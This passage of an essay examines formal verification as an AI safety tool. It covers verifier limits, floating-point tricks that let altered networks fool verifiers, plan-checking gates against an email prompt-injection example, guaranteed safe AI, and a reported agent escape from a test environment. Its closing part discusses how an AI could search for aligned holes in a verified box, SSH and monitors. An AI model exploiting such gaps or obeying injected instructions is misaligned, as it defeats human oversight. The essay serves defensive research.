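4. In fact, the total is (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a, which lies between −2 and 2.

If the output had to stay below 3, the simple verifier could not confirm this. Better verifiers track how each result depends on the original inputs, so they would find the correct limits here. When their limits are still too loose, they split the problem into cases according to which neurons output zero and calculate new limits for each case.

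The number of cases to check can double with every neuron. One standard test uses small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons, which allows up to about 10^90 cases. Verifiers can usually rule out large groups of cases at once, but no known method is fast for every network.

### The size of the networks

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the networks used in 2025, which include these four kinds:

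| Network | Parameters | What the verifiers try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Everything in a region around known sentences gets the right label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice follows given rules about the positions and speeds of the aircraft |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing any colour values by up to 1/255 of their range does not change the label |
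| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing some or all of a picture's 150,528 values slightly does not change the label |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition. Leading companies keep the sizes of their best models secret, but Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

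The gap is larger for transformers, the design behind today's language models. Kimi K2 is about 13 million times the size of the larger vision transformer in the table. The team that proposed the two vision transformers for the competition gave them few, narrow layers because transformers are hard to verify. The two models labelled only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

The sentence classifiers come closest to a chatbot. One detects when a person asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier then labels. The verifiers check only the classifier, so they prove nothing about the language model. It might turn an unusual wording of the question into numbers outside the verified region.

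More hardware would help somewhat. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two graphics chips. One method halved the memory each chip needed, but for a six-layer network it moved the calculated limits by more than 700, which made them useless. The other method left the limits unchanged but reduced peak memory use by only 34% to 39%. Neither method removes the exponential growth in the number of cases.

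The verifiers also don't give a safety gate the main benefit of a proof, which is that nobody has to trust the program that found it. A proof assistant can have a small kernel check its proof, but most network verifiers only report "verified", so people have to trust the whole verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists requiring proofs of such verdicts as a longer-term goal. Until then, the organisers rely on tests and penalties. In 2025, a wrong answer lost 150 points and a correct one earned 10. That year, one set of networks had hidden violations in every test, so any "verified" result was almost certainly due to a bug.

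### When the order of addition matters

Verifiers usually prove facts about an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. A real network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so its output can depend on the order of the calculations.

A calculator that keeps three significant digits can give different answers for the sum of 1,000, 1 and −1,000, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,000 + 1 to 1,000, then adds −1,000 and gets 0. If it adds 1,000 and −1,000 first, it gets 0, then adds 1 and gets 1. Both calculations follow the rules, but only the second gives the exact answer. The same thing happens in the 32-bit format that many networks use if we replace 1,000 with 16,777,216.

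A single neuron in a large network may add thousands of numbers. A graphics chip divides them into groups, adds the groups in parallel and combines the totals. The grouping can affect the result, and it can depend on the type of chip, the software library and the *batch size*, which is how many inputs the network processes at once. According to *TAO* (2025), results also vary because software merges several operations into one and because parallel tasks finish in a different order. A company may process many users' requests together, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are asking questions at the time. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which word a language model picks when two are almost equally likely. The model writes one word at a time, so that choice can change everything after it.

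Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether floating-point error matters for verified networks. They darkened pictures that a verifier had certified until it would only just certify them. Then they searched for a permitted change that made the running network give a different label. They tried 32 pictures from each of two collections, with five methods of computing the network's arithmetic, and found such a change in 82 of the 320 cases. Every method had some failures, and one fast method accounted for 32 of the 82.

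A safety margin, such as verifying a network for slightly larger changes than it needs to withstand, might be enough against accidental errors in an ordinary network. But Jia and Rinard point out that a margin guarantees nothing, because someone who designs a network can make it magnify rounding errors until they exceed any margin.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately altered several versions of a network that reads handwritten digits so that their behaviour depended on how the computer carried out the arithmetic. An altered network read about 98% of digits correctly in some settings and almost none in others. For one of these networks, changing the batch size on the same chip was enough to cause the difference. Each of the eight well-known verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the altered networks.

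Many of these verifiers correctly calculated bounds for the ideal network, but the network that people would run was a different mathematical object. The Lean function with two meanings created the same kind of gap between what a theorem described and what a computer ran. This gap is especially dangerous when an AI designs its successor, because the AI would choose the successor's weights and might know which chips will run them.

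There are several ways to close the gap:

- **Fix the order of operations.** Szász and colleagues say that a common verification method becomes reliable if it follows exactly the same order and rounding as the running network. But making calculations repeatable can slow a network down.
- **Use whole numbers.** Whole numbers that fit in the available space give the same sum in any order. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that use only coarse, evenly spaced values, but researchers know less about training and verifying them.
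- **Verify the program that runs the network.** *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes attempts to do this, usually with the network written out as a program in C. The standard file format for networks leaves out too many details of the calculation for such a proof.

A proof from the first or last method may hold for only one combination of chip and software, so a new generation of chips could require a new proof even if the weights stayed the same. None of the three methods protects against later faults, such as bit flips in the stored weights, or defines "safe". Several researchers therefore propose proving something other than a fact about the weights.

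### Proving the program instead of the network

As in the 2023 proposal, Tegmark wants neural networks to turn what they learn into formally verified programs, and people to deploy only those programs. He compares the network to a scientist who discovers a better way to fly a rocket to a space station. People would ask the scientist for a program and verify it, rather than have the scientist steer the rocket.

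The guarantee is that the program meets its specification, regardless of how the network found the program. Tegmark's group is working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

The approach works only for skills that someone can write out as a program. People can write down the rules of long division, but not how they recognise a friend's face. Programmers turned to neural networks for tasks like face recognition partly because they had failed to write adequate rules by hand. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to write out a larger share of what they know. He reports that AI systems' success rate at proving existing code correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. People supplied both the code and the specification in those tests, so the result shows that AI is getting better at writing proofs, but not that a network can turn its tacit skills into readable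 code.

The proof also doesn't cover the network that wrote the program. A network used to design the next one has to run somewhere, even if people never release it, and it could escape from there, as OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. In a chain built this way, people could trust each verified program but would have no guarantee about the network that wrote it.

### A proof for every action

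In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer proposes letting the network run but requiring a proof before it acts. The first example is an assistant that can read and send email. Someone asks it to summarise their inbox, which contains a message from an attacker telling the assistant to send the summary to an outside address. The assistant may obey, because language models can't reliably distinguish instructions from the text they are meant to process.

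Meijer's design has three steps:

1. Before reading any email, the AI writes a complete plan in a restricted format, such as "fetch the emails, summarise them, show the summary to the user".
2. A separate program checks the plan against a policy, for example that nothing from the inbox may go to an outside address.
3. The computer carries out the plan only if it passes.

The attacker's email can't add a step, because the plan is already fixed when the assistant reads the email. If the attacker's instruction reaches the assistant earlier, for instance hidden in the description of its email tool, the plan may include the forbidden step, but the check rejects it.

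The policy must be strong enough to rule out unwanted side effects. Meijer describes an agent that is asked to delete two text files and plans to delete every text file on the computer. If the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, the plan satisfies it. The specification must also require the other files to remain. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, called the *frame problem*, in 1969. If a successor could change almost anything, listing everything it must leave unchanged would be very hard.

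Each plan is guaranteed to obey the policy only if the tools work as described. A tool that can do more than described, like the package registry in the OpenAI escape, could still defeat the guarantee. The guarantee also largely excludes the content of the results, so the assistant could write a false or manipulative summary and still obey the policy by showing it only to the right person. Meijer adds that some checks have to wait until the plan is running, because the necessary facts aren't available earlier.

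A series of permitted actions can also cause harm that no single action would. An assistant might send a confidential summary to a colleague, as the policy allows, and the colleague's assistant might use it in a message to a customer. To prevent this, the policy would have to cover the information in every system that receives it.

This approach has a large advantage for a chain of successors because the policy and the checker don't depend on the network's weights, so people can replace the network without proving anything new. The guarantee lasts as long as every successor has to act through the same gate. But this protection is much narrower than a proof that the successor is safe, and it's unclear how useful a successor would be if it needed a formal proof for every action.

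### Guarantees about a model of the world

A policy about files and emails does not describe what happens outside the computer. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, which combines three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. The model can include both probabilities and uncertainty that can't be expressed as a probability. The proof might show that the chance of harm stays below a chosen limit.

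The chemical tank controller is a simple case. In its world model, the pressure rises by at most 5 units per step and stops rising when the inlet is shut. Suppose a neural network now decides when to open the inlet, but a small verified program overrides it and shuts the inlet whenever the pressure is 90 or more. The earlier proof that the pressure never exceeds 95 still holds, whatever the network does and however many times people replace it.

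This works because someone can measure the danger and because shutting the inlet is always safe. A successor that did scientific research would have no such measure of danger, and stopping it might not undo the harm if it had already published a dangerous method.

The British research agency ARIA funds work on such guarantees through a programme called Safeguarded AI. *Safeguarded AI*, by the programme's director, Ammann, explains how its plans had changed by May 2026. The programme originally aimed partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". It now considers timely international agreement less likely and concentrates on making society more resilient. AI had also improved faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools. It is starting with cybersecurity, where engineers already have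 some evidence from practice. In an earlier American project, verified components, including seL4, held up against sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter that carried people.

The programme is exploring a technique called the *neural certificate*. When a ball rolls in a bowl with friction, its total energy keeps falling, so we know it will settle without having to predict its exact path. Engineers look for a similar quantity to prove that a more complicated system is stable. If they can't find a formula for one, they can train a neural network to calculate it and then verify that the network's output always falls as the system runs.

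But verifying the certificate can again mean verifying a neural network, with the same problems of size and arithmetic. One test in the 2025 competition, on a drone's controller, had only 275 parameters. It also replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof about this system would therefore apply to an approximation of a simplified model of the drone.

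Ammann accepts that such guarantees are relative to a formal model and suggests watching for observations that contradict it. In the tank example, if the pressure rose by 7 units in one step from just below 90, a monitor would detect that the model was wrong while the pressure was still below the limit of 100. If the pressure rose by 12, it would exceed the limit before the monitor could react.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

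Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification cannot rule out most of the dangers that worry AI researchers. Dickson's example of successful verification is the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. Engineers used formal tools to check part of its design for every possible error, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would have left about 80% of it.

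Living things are much harder to model than landers. One example of guaranteed safe AI is a machine that makes DNA only if it has a proof that the risk of harm is low. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus would affect people could require simulating a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulation, someone would still have to measure the body's starting state. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

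Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. Someone using a chatbot can't inspect the remote computer it runs on. Ammann lists the same problem among the programme's open questions.

AI has since become far better at writing proofs, as Dickson granted it would, but he was objecting to the lack of models and measurements, which better provers do not supply. That objection is strongest against proofs that need an exact prediction. A model can instead allow for a wide range of outcomes, as the tank's model does. Similarly, a machine could refuse every DNA sequence that is not on an approved list. It would then not need to simulate a body, but it would reject many useful sequences, and people would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

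Omohundro replied that engineers already build millions of reliable bridges without simulating every atom. They use design rules and know the conditions under which those rules work. An AI could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or an expert. Omohundro granted that nobody can prevent all physical failures, but thought people could put limits on how likely those failures are and how much damage they do.

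Another participant objected that bridge rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that followed every rule and still had a fatal weakness. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice is not good enough against powerful adversaries. He argued that people should instead prove a system safe against every attack available to a specified kind of adversary.

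This exchange matters more for successors than the virus examples do. A proof that a successor follows a list of design rules would be reassuring if its designer shared the rules' purpose, but if the designer was looking for gaps in them, the proof would show only that the successor followed the rules as written. A proof of safety against every attack would be better, but someone would have to list what the attacker can do, and the attacks that broke Meltdown-era processors used an effect that earlier models had left out.

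Omohundro also narrowed the aims of the 2023 proposal. He said the work should start with more ordinary questions, such as whether a program has security holes, whether a computer carried out a calculation correctly and where a component came from. He would not start by deciding which DNA sequences are safe or finding bad thoughts inside huge neural networks. The ordinary questions are much more realistic aims, but answering all of them would not show that a neural network is safe.

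### One layer among several

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, has given up on proving facts about the learned network itself, partly because of a 2024 study by Jason Gross and colleagues. They tried to shorten such proofs by using an understanding of how a network works. Even for a tiny transformer on a toy task, the computation needed to check a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. At that rate, checking the proof for a network ten times as wide would take almost a thousand times as much computation.

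Dougherty would use verification to strengthen the systems around the AI. These include ordinary infrastructure, such as SSH and the software that runs power grids, so that an escaped AI would find less to exploit. They also include a "box" that lets the AI affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification. The box resembles Meijer's design, but it is meant to hold an AI that might be actively trying to escape.

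Dougherty compares the whole defence to slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. A proof can make one slice nearly solid by removing the differences between a program and its specification, but it doesn't remove side channels or mistakes in the specification. He thinks a capable enough AI could probably still get out of a verified box. He is betting that AI systems will become very good at writing proofs before they become that dangerous, which would leave time to use them to build better defences.

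The comparison with cheese is slightly too comforting, because an AI trying to get out would search for holes that line up. The false Collatz proof got past two Lean kernels this way. Very different layers should be harder to defeat together. An AI that found a side channel in its box might still need a fault in SSH to reach another machine, and people might notice the traffic. But if the same AI had written the box, the SSH program and the monitoring software, along with their specifications, it could have left matching holes in all of them.
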